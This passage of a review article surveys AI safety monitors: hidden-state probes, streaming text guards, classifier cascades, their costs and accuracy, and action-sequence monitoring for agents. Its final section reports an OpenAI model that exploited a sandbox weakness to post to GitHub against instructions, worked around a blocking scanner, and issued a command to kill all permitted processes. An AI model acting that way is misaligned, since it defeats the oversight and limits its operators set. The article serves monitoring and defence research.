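| 2 | Original | Safe opening, safe continuation | False alarms caused by the opening |
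| 3 | Original | Background or disclaimer, then unsafe content | Detection after a safe opening |
| 4 | Original, with background text added | Unsafe | Effect of a complicated question |
| 5 | One unsafe question among safe ones | Safe answers, then unsafe content | Both complications together |

The Sing Team took examples from existing safety datasets and kept only those whose labels three language models all accepted. To find the onset, the team had one of those models classify the first sentence, then the first two together, and so on until it classified the text as unsafe. The onset is the start of the last sentence added. This avoids labelling isolated words, whose harmfulness depends on context. The core set has 210 examples that people checked, and a larger set has 2,428.

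Token AUROC measures how well a monitor's scores separate tokens after the onset from tokens before it and tokens in safe responses. FineHarm, the older dataset used to train the Streaming Content Monitor, is included for comparison. Qwen3Guard-Stream reads text, and the other four monitors read hidden states.

| Monitor | Response AUROC, core set | Token AUROC, core set | Token AUROC, larger set | Token AUROC, FineHarm |
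|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (4B, strict) | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.954 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B, strict) | 0.962 | 0.868 | 0.845 | 0.955 |
| Probe, uniform averaging | 0.968 | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| Probe, *Constitutional Classifiers++* weighting | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.956 |
| Kelp | 0.994 | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.951 |
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 |

SingProbe ties with the 8-billion-parameter text guard on FineHarm, where harm is spread through the response, and leads by 8 to 9 points on SingStreamBench. This is better evidence for reading hidden states than the streaming results of Guan and colleagues, but the same team built SingStreamBench and the probe, and the text guard was trained on different data. Even with uniform averaging, the probe beats both text guards at the token level, so its lead doesn't depend only on the Sing Team's training objective.

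These scores measure how promptly a probe detects a failure once it starts, not whether it gives early warning. Every token before the onset counts as safe, so a probe that correctly predicted the failure 30 tokens ahead would score lower for it. Token AUROC also doesn't set a threshold, so it doesn't show when an alarm would go off in use.

In a separate experiment, the Sing Team tested whether SingProbe's score could forecast unsafe text. They took 500 questions, each paired with the safe opening of a response, and recorded the score at the opening's last token. The model then wrote eight continuations of each opening, and a text guard judged them. About 2% of continuations were unsafe in the lowest-scoring group, compared with 43% in the highest-scoring group and 12% overall.

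The score therefore helps predict harm that hasn't been written yet. But more than half of the continuations in the riskiest group were safe, so stopping all of them would stop more safe responses than unsafe ones. Some of the score's predictive power may also come from the question rather than the opening, because 350 of the 500 openings came from responses that had originally turned unsafe. Comparing this score with one taken before the response began would show how much the opening adds.

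### What a probe learns from a copied label

Most probes learn from one label per response, copied to every token or step. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, worked out what such a probe learns if training succeeds. Let Y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let h_1, …, h_t be the hidden states up to step t. The prediction that minimises the loss is

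c_t = P(Y = 1 | h_1, …, h_t)

c_t is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the reasoning so far, and 1 − c_t is the probability of failure.

The score therefore may not change sharply when an error occurs. If the model makes a sign error but usually catches such errors, its chance of success may fall only from 0.70 to 0.65. A fatal error in a problem the model would probably have failed anyway may lower it only from 0.12 to 0.03. The score can also fall without any error, for example when the model chooses a valid but difficult method. A threshold on this score triggers an alarm when failure has become likely, which may be well before or after the mistake.

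Subhnil and colleagues tested this on hard maths problems with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They divided each chain of thought into steps of at least 400 tokens and sampled continuations from about 60% of the steps. The share of continuations that reached the right answer showed whether the model could still recover. They sorted wrong solutions into three types:

- In a capability gap, the success rate was never above 10%, even at the start.
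- In a single-step failure, it was above 10% at first, but from one step onwards it never rose above 10% again.
- In a near miss, the model could still have recovered at the last point tested.

A probe trained on copied labels predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier based on 11 features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. At the last step, the probe still predicted at least a 50% chance of a correct answer in 81% of the larger model's single-step failures, compared with 47% of its near misses. Its predictions were thus most confident in many of the cases already beyond recovery.

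The probability of success tended to be lower at the failing step than at other steps. Among steps at a similar position, this difference remained in the larger model but disappeared in the smaller one.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Better labels might solve the problem, so Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe on the failing steps themselves. The probe had an easier task than a live monitor because it could use the whole chain of thought. The failing step usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through in the smaller model and 75% in the larger one, so they compared the probe with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the way through.

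| Method | Model | Within two steps of the failing step | Length rule on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on failing steps | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Probe trained on success rates, hidden states only | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |
| Same probe with next-token statistics added | 8B | 40.5% | 50.3% |

The probe trained on failing steps did not beat the length rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training settings. These probes therefore extracted little, if any, information about the failing step beyond length.

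Searching with new continuations worked much better. It found the failing step to within two steps in 80.4% of cases, after checking 6.6 points per solution. This comparison is biased toward the search, which used the same sampled continuations that defined the correct failing step. The search also takes a lot of compute, because each point requires four to eight continuations.

The labels are probably part of the problem. Subhnil and colleagues had two sets of labels for the smaller model, made with different numbers of continuations, and the two sets differed on the type of failure in 84 of 815 shared cases. In about half of the solutions, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. The study covers one model family and a few probe designs, so a better probe might still find the step.

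However, no probe can always detect the point of no return as it happens, because whether a step was decisive depends partly on what the model writes afterwards. When several continuations are possible, the text so far doesn't determine which one will follow, and neither do the hidden states, which are themselves determined by that text. A live monitor can still estimate the risk. Subhnil and colleagues didn't measure how often this limit matters, so it may not explain their probes' results.

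### What an early alarm is worth

An application can respond to an early alarm by stopping the response, going back and sampling a different continuation, or changing how the model picks its next tokens. The importance of timing depends on the failure. A loop in Apertus wastes a median of about 3,300 tokens, so an alarm 100 tokens late still avoids nearly all of that waste. With dangerous instructions, a delay of one sentence may be too long. But if the application holds back 40 tokens before showing them to the user, an alarm can be up to 40 tokens late and still be in time, so a buffer can partly replace a forecast.

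The Sing Team tried resampling on 16 questions with safe openings that could lead to either safe or unsafe responses. They generated 24 continuations of each opening, each 64 tokens long, then had the model complete each continuation eight times. About 76% of the completed responses were unsafe. Discarding the half of the continuations with the highest SingProbe scores reduced this to 53%, and discarding the highest-scoring 90% reduced it to about 22%. The 64 new tokens may already have contained harm, so the reduction probably reflects both detecting existing harm and forecasting later harm.

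They also tested rewriting with SingProbe-Med, which monitors a 100-billion-parameter model for medical errors. One of its signals estimates whether an error will appear within the next 32 tokens. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system compares the model's next-token scores with those of a copy trained to make medical errors, and favours tokens that the copy scores lower. In 55% of the harmful responses that raised an alarm, the first alarm came at or before the point where the error could be confirmed. The monitor caught 51.7% of harmful responses when it could flag up to 10% of harmless ones, and 12.0% when the limit was 1%.

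The rewriting turned 25.0% of wrong answers into answers that a judge no longer called wrong, though only half of these became clearly safe. It also made 1.8% of all safe answers worse, and 6.8% of those where the system intervened, which implies that it intervened on about 27% of safe answers. Limiting each intervention to 64 tokens kept most of the benefit but raised that 1.8% to 2.5%.

False alarms can do harm even when the application doesn't block anything. When the Sing Team applied the correction to every response, scores fell on five of six general benchmarks, and accuracy on competition maths dropped from 66.7% to 60.0%. Response time rose from 37 seconds to 61. It was an estimated 39 seconds when the correction ran for only 64 tokens after an alarm.

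For loops, the trade-off between early warnings and false alarms depends heavily on the threshold. About 3.2% of the Apertus test responses looped, so 10,000 similar responses would contain 320 loops. At the 5% setting, the probe of De Negri and colleagues would give early warning of about 210 of them and interrupt about 540 healthy responses. At the 1% setting, it would give about 134 early warnings and 136 false alarms. The 5% setting may be worthwhile if a false alarm only leads to a second attempt, but the operator might prefer to wait until the loop has started if a false alarm would end a good answer.

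## Which methods run in deployed systems, and how are they combined?

Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed this deployment, which aims to catch people seeking help with attacks such as cyberattacks. They don't identify which of the probes they tested Google deployed. Their experiments cover only prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they support using probes on prompts but don't show that Google monitors hidden states while Gemini answers.

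Constitutional Classifiers++, a system documented by Anthropic, does monitor answers as Claude writes them. It runs a probe on every exchange and calls a separate text classifier when the probe's score is high. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real conversations without acting on them, so the figures describe what it would have refused.

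There is less evidence about other systems. *SingProbe Technical Report* lists Alibaba's Kelp among industrial systems, but *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results from open models, not a live product. The results for SingProbe and Speculative Probing also come only from open models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system from 2025 in which a fast text classifier picks out sensitive topics, such as biology, for a slower classifier to check. OpenAI has since added a different kind of monitor for long tasks inside the company.

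### Short training prompts and long real ones

Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. Training a probe on prompts that long is expensive because the hidden states don't fit in the chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues found that it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, so they trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones where the harmful request was only a small part of the text.

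Averaging dilutes such a request, and attention pooling can fail for the same reason. Suppose a request has 100 tokens, each with 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a 1,000-token prompt, the request gets 10,000 / (10,000 + 900), or 92%, of the total weight. In a 900,000-token prompt, it gets 1.1%.

Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax for this problem, since ordinary tokens can't dilute a maximum. But a long prompt also gives a harmless token many more chances to score high. Their other main design takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages:

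score = highest value over t of (a_(t−9)·v_(t−9) + … + a_t·v_t) / (a_(t−9) + … + a_t)

Here v_j is the score of token j and a_j is its attention weight. Tokens outside the window can't lower a harmful passage's score, and a single odd token usually affects the score less than it would affect a plain maximum.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
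| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The rolling attention probe performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts and took fewer resources to train. Kramár and colleagues also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It produced designs similar to MultiMax, and the best one performed about as well overall as the rolling attention probe.

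With the length problem solved, the probe was still unreliable on other unfamiliar prompts. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those from automated red-teaming, in which a language model writes the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious as a miss, so a probe can have a low overall error and still miss many attacks.

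### Sending uncertain cases to a second monitor

A cascade runs a low-compute monitor on everything and sends some cases to one that uses more compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) describe their cascade as the first to combine probes with language-model monitors. They wanted to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as those about a medical emergency. They trained an attention probe on Llama 3.3 70B's hidden states from synthetic conversations and tested it on six other datasets.

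The cascade works in four steps:

1. The probe scores every conversation.
2. The system ranks the scores and selects the k% closest to the median, where the probe is least certain.
3. A language model scores the selected conversations.
4. The system averages the two scores for those conversations and keeps the probe's score for the rest.

With 1,000 conversations and k = 10, the language model would read those ranked from about 451 to 550. If the probe gave one of them 0.48 and the language model gave it 0.90, the final score would be 0.69.

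At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe alone caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither should make decisions that directly affect users, but that the probe could serve as a first filter. The probe used about a millionth as much compute as some language models that performed similarly.

One cascade ran a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 40% of the cases and ranked cases as well as that model did when it ran on all of them. Adding a language model weaker than the probe also improved the results, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. But no cascade did better than the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B that ran on every case.

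The routing rule suits the test data better than real traffic. Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between high-stakes cases and the rest. If only one case in 1,000 is harmful, the cases around the median are almost all harmless, and the harmful ones should be near the top of the ranking. A deployed cascade therefore needs thresholds based on the scores themselves.

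Kramár and colleagues used two such thresholds. Cases scoring below the lower one were classified as harmless, those above the upper one were classified as harmful, and those in between were sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more cases to Flash eventually increased the error, presumably because the probe was more accurate than Flash on the cases it classified with high confidence.

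The evidence for this improvement is weak because the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The cost saving is much clearer. A cascade that defers 8% of cases should cost roughly 8% as much as running Flash on everything, if the deferred prompts are of average length. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade with a lower error than Flash at about 1/50 of the cost, presumably at a different setting.

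### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's cascade has a single threshold for escalation, and its first stage runs throughout generation. When the probe's score passes the threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt together with the response so far. The final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where each z is a score before the sigmoid. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8, so a confident classifier can overrule a mildly suspicious probe.

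In the shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, the classifier would process about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. The probe could escalate over 100 times as many exchanges as the system flagged because each escalation only requires more computation.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others that guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They paid people to attack each system and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

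| System | Compute, relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and outputs | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

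The cascade that starts with a probe uses roughly an eighth as much compute as the one that starts with a small text classifier. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small text classifier takes about a third of a unit and sends on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and sends on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055.

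The evidence that the last system is also the most secure is weaker. If it were only as secure as the cascade of two text classifiers, there would still be about a 48% chance of attackers finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The probe also did not reduce refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, but their newer version of that design refused only 0.073%. The next two systems, which had no probe, refused less than the final one.

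A separate experiment gives better evidence that probes catch attacks that text classifiers miss. Cunningham and colleagues tested single monitors and pairs on the same jailbreak attempts, with each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat exchanges. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks succeed than either did alone, and fewer than two text classifiers together. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the other text classifier's scores did.

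This comparison tests pairs of monitors against single monitors at the same false-positive rate, which the studies of harmful responses and reward hacking mostly did not do. One weakness is that Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the test data, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier. Another is that the probe read the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku, so some of the benefit may have come from using a second, stronger model.

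### Why a second check matters when harm is rare

When harmful responses are rarer, a larger share of a monitor's alarms are false. Suppose 1,000 of a million responses are harmful, and a cascade uses two monitors that Guan and colleagues tested. The rolling probe (recall 0.913, false-positive rate 0.017) checks every response, and the text monitor Qwen3Guard-Stream (recall 0.948, false-positive rate 0.058) then checks the ones the probe flags.

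| | Harmful responses flagged | Safe responses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 913 | 16,983 | 5% |
| Probe, then text monitor, with independent errors | 866 | 985 | 47% |

The second check misses 47 harmful responses and removes about 16,000 false alarms. But the two monitors' errors probably aren't independent, since a safe answer about explosives could easily trigger both. If the text monitor also flagged half of the probe's false alarms, 8,492 would remain and precision would be 9%.

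Dependence between the monitors has much less effect on the number of harmful responses caught. The text monitor misses only 52 of the 1,000 harmful responses, so the pair must catch between 861 and 913. To estimate the benefit of a cascade, an operator therefore mainly needs to know how often both monitors flag the same safe responses.

Precision also depends on how common the harm is. If 10 responses in a million were harmful, the same two monitors with independent errors would flag about 9 of them and 986 safe ones, for a precision below 1%. The true rate may well be this low for weapons-related requests. A system that flags 0.05% of traffic can't catch more than 500 harmful responses in a million.

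### What monitoring costs

The monitors that need the least extra compute reuse computation the model has already done. The figures below measure different things on different systems, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Monitor | Reported extra cost |
|---|---|
| SingProbe | Less than 0.5% more serving time |
| Kelp | Less than 0.5 milliseconds per token |
| Speculative Probing | Less than 1% for each additional task |
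| Constitutional Classifiers++ | About 1% more compute |
| First Constitutional Classifiers | 23% more compute |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, monitoring Qwen3-8B | 79.4% more running time, in the *AERIC* tests |

The Sing Team measured its own probe's overhead on the model Ling-3.0-flash. The probe runs inside SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving language models, so the operator doesn't need a separate guard service. The figure for Constitutional Classifiers++ comes from Anthropic and covers both stages, including the text classifier.

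Kelp shows that a more elaborate probe can still be cheap. It has 20 million parameters and keeps a memory that it updates at every token. A learned gate g, between 0 and 1, controls how much each number in the memory changes:

new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × candidate

Kelp calculates the candidate from the current hidden state and the old memory. If the old value is 0.2 and the candidate is 0.9, a gate of 0.8 gives a new value of 0.76, while a gate of 0.1 gives 0.27. So Kelp can react quickly to clear evidence and slowly to weak evidence, whereas an exponential moving average always uses the same λ. At 40 tokens per second, each token takes 25 milliseconds, so Kelp would add at most 2% to the generation time.

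Kelp also extrapolates the latest change in its memory to predict rising risk. But during use it extends each change by only 1/2,048, or 0.05%, so this step can provide almost no warning. In tests where one flagged token was enough to stop a response, Kelp's average F1 was 15.61% higher than the best earlier method's. Most of that gain presumably comes from the memory and the training method.

Speculative Probing also saves work by letting the monitor's learned vectors reuse intermediate results that the small layer that drafts upcoming tokens has already stored for the text so far. Zhang and colleagues then discard the vectors' outputs so that the monitor doesn't affect later drafts. Several monitors can share the stored results, and each adds its own vectors and classifier, which together have up to about 20,000 parameters.

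This requires a model with a drafting layer. Some recent open models, including Qwen3.5 and GLM 5.2, come with one, and developers can add one to others. Probes on Qwen's built-in layers were 4 to 12 percentage points more accurate on most tasks than probes on a layer added later to MiniCPM4.1, though the base models also differed. A monitor that updates at every token may need much more computation, because it would have to run the drafting layer again each time.

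### What each method can see in use

Low compute use doesn't help an operator who can't access the model's hidden states, or whose probe no longer fits the model after an update. The table compares the methods on four practical questions.

| Method | Who can run it | After a model update | Unfamiliar inputs | Harm spread over many calls or agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | Anyone who receives the text | Still runs, but needs a new accuracy check | Depends on the guard's training and policy | Misses it unless the operator supplies the other calls |
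| Streaming text monitor | Anyone who receives the text as it appears | Same | Same, and it must also handle fragments | Same |
| Endpoint probe | Whoever runs the model | Needs retraining and a new threshold | Can miss a short passage in a long prompt | Reads one position in one call |
| Process-level probe | Whoever runs the model | Needs retraining and a new threshold | Depends heavily on how it combines tokens | Reads one call, including any earlier turns in it |
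| Chain-of-thought monitor | The provider, or a customer who receives the reasoning | Needs a new check that the reasoning is still informative | Can use a general-purpose model | May reveal a plan, but only if the model writes it down |
| Monitor of action sequences | Whoever can record the agent's actions | Needs new tests on long tasks | Little published evidence | Can connect the steps that it has on record |

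Retraining a linear probe is a small job, but the operator has to repeat it for every model.

Labelled examples from real use can help a probe handle unfamiliar inputs. In the tests by McKenzie and colleagues, as few as 32 such examples noticeably improved a probe trained on synthetic conversations. That probe had picked up misleading cues. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

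People can deliberately evade all of these monitors, and many of the comparisons between them leave out attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Monitoring a sequence of actions

An AI agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had given a limited number of its staff access to the model, and paused that access after the model took actions that earlier tests had not revealed.

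In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark came with instructions to submit them to GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to contain it, then posted the results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to access other systems' private solutions. The model worked around the scanner and described doing so in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

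OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. This is process-level monitoring in a broader sense, since the steps are the agent's actions instead of tokens. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the monitor also reads hidden states.

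To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. One miss was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI gives no recall or false-positive rate, and the reruns didn't always reproduce the original behaviour. OpenAI restored limited access and, as of 20 July, had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

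According to the blog thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". He said the company had moved a lot of compute to alignment research and "these new monitoring systems". OpenAI had also paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks, and kept a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards.

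The monitor that OpenAI described in July follows one session at a time. If several agents each carry out a harmless-looking part of a harmful task, a monitor would need to combine their records to recognise the harm. The same applies when a person splits a task across separate conversations or accounts. A more accurate probe on each response wouldn't solve this, because no single response contains all the evidence.
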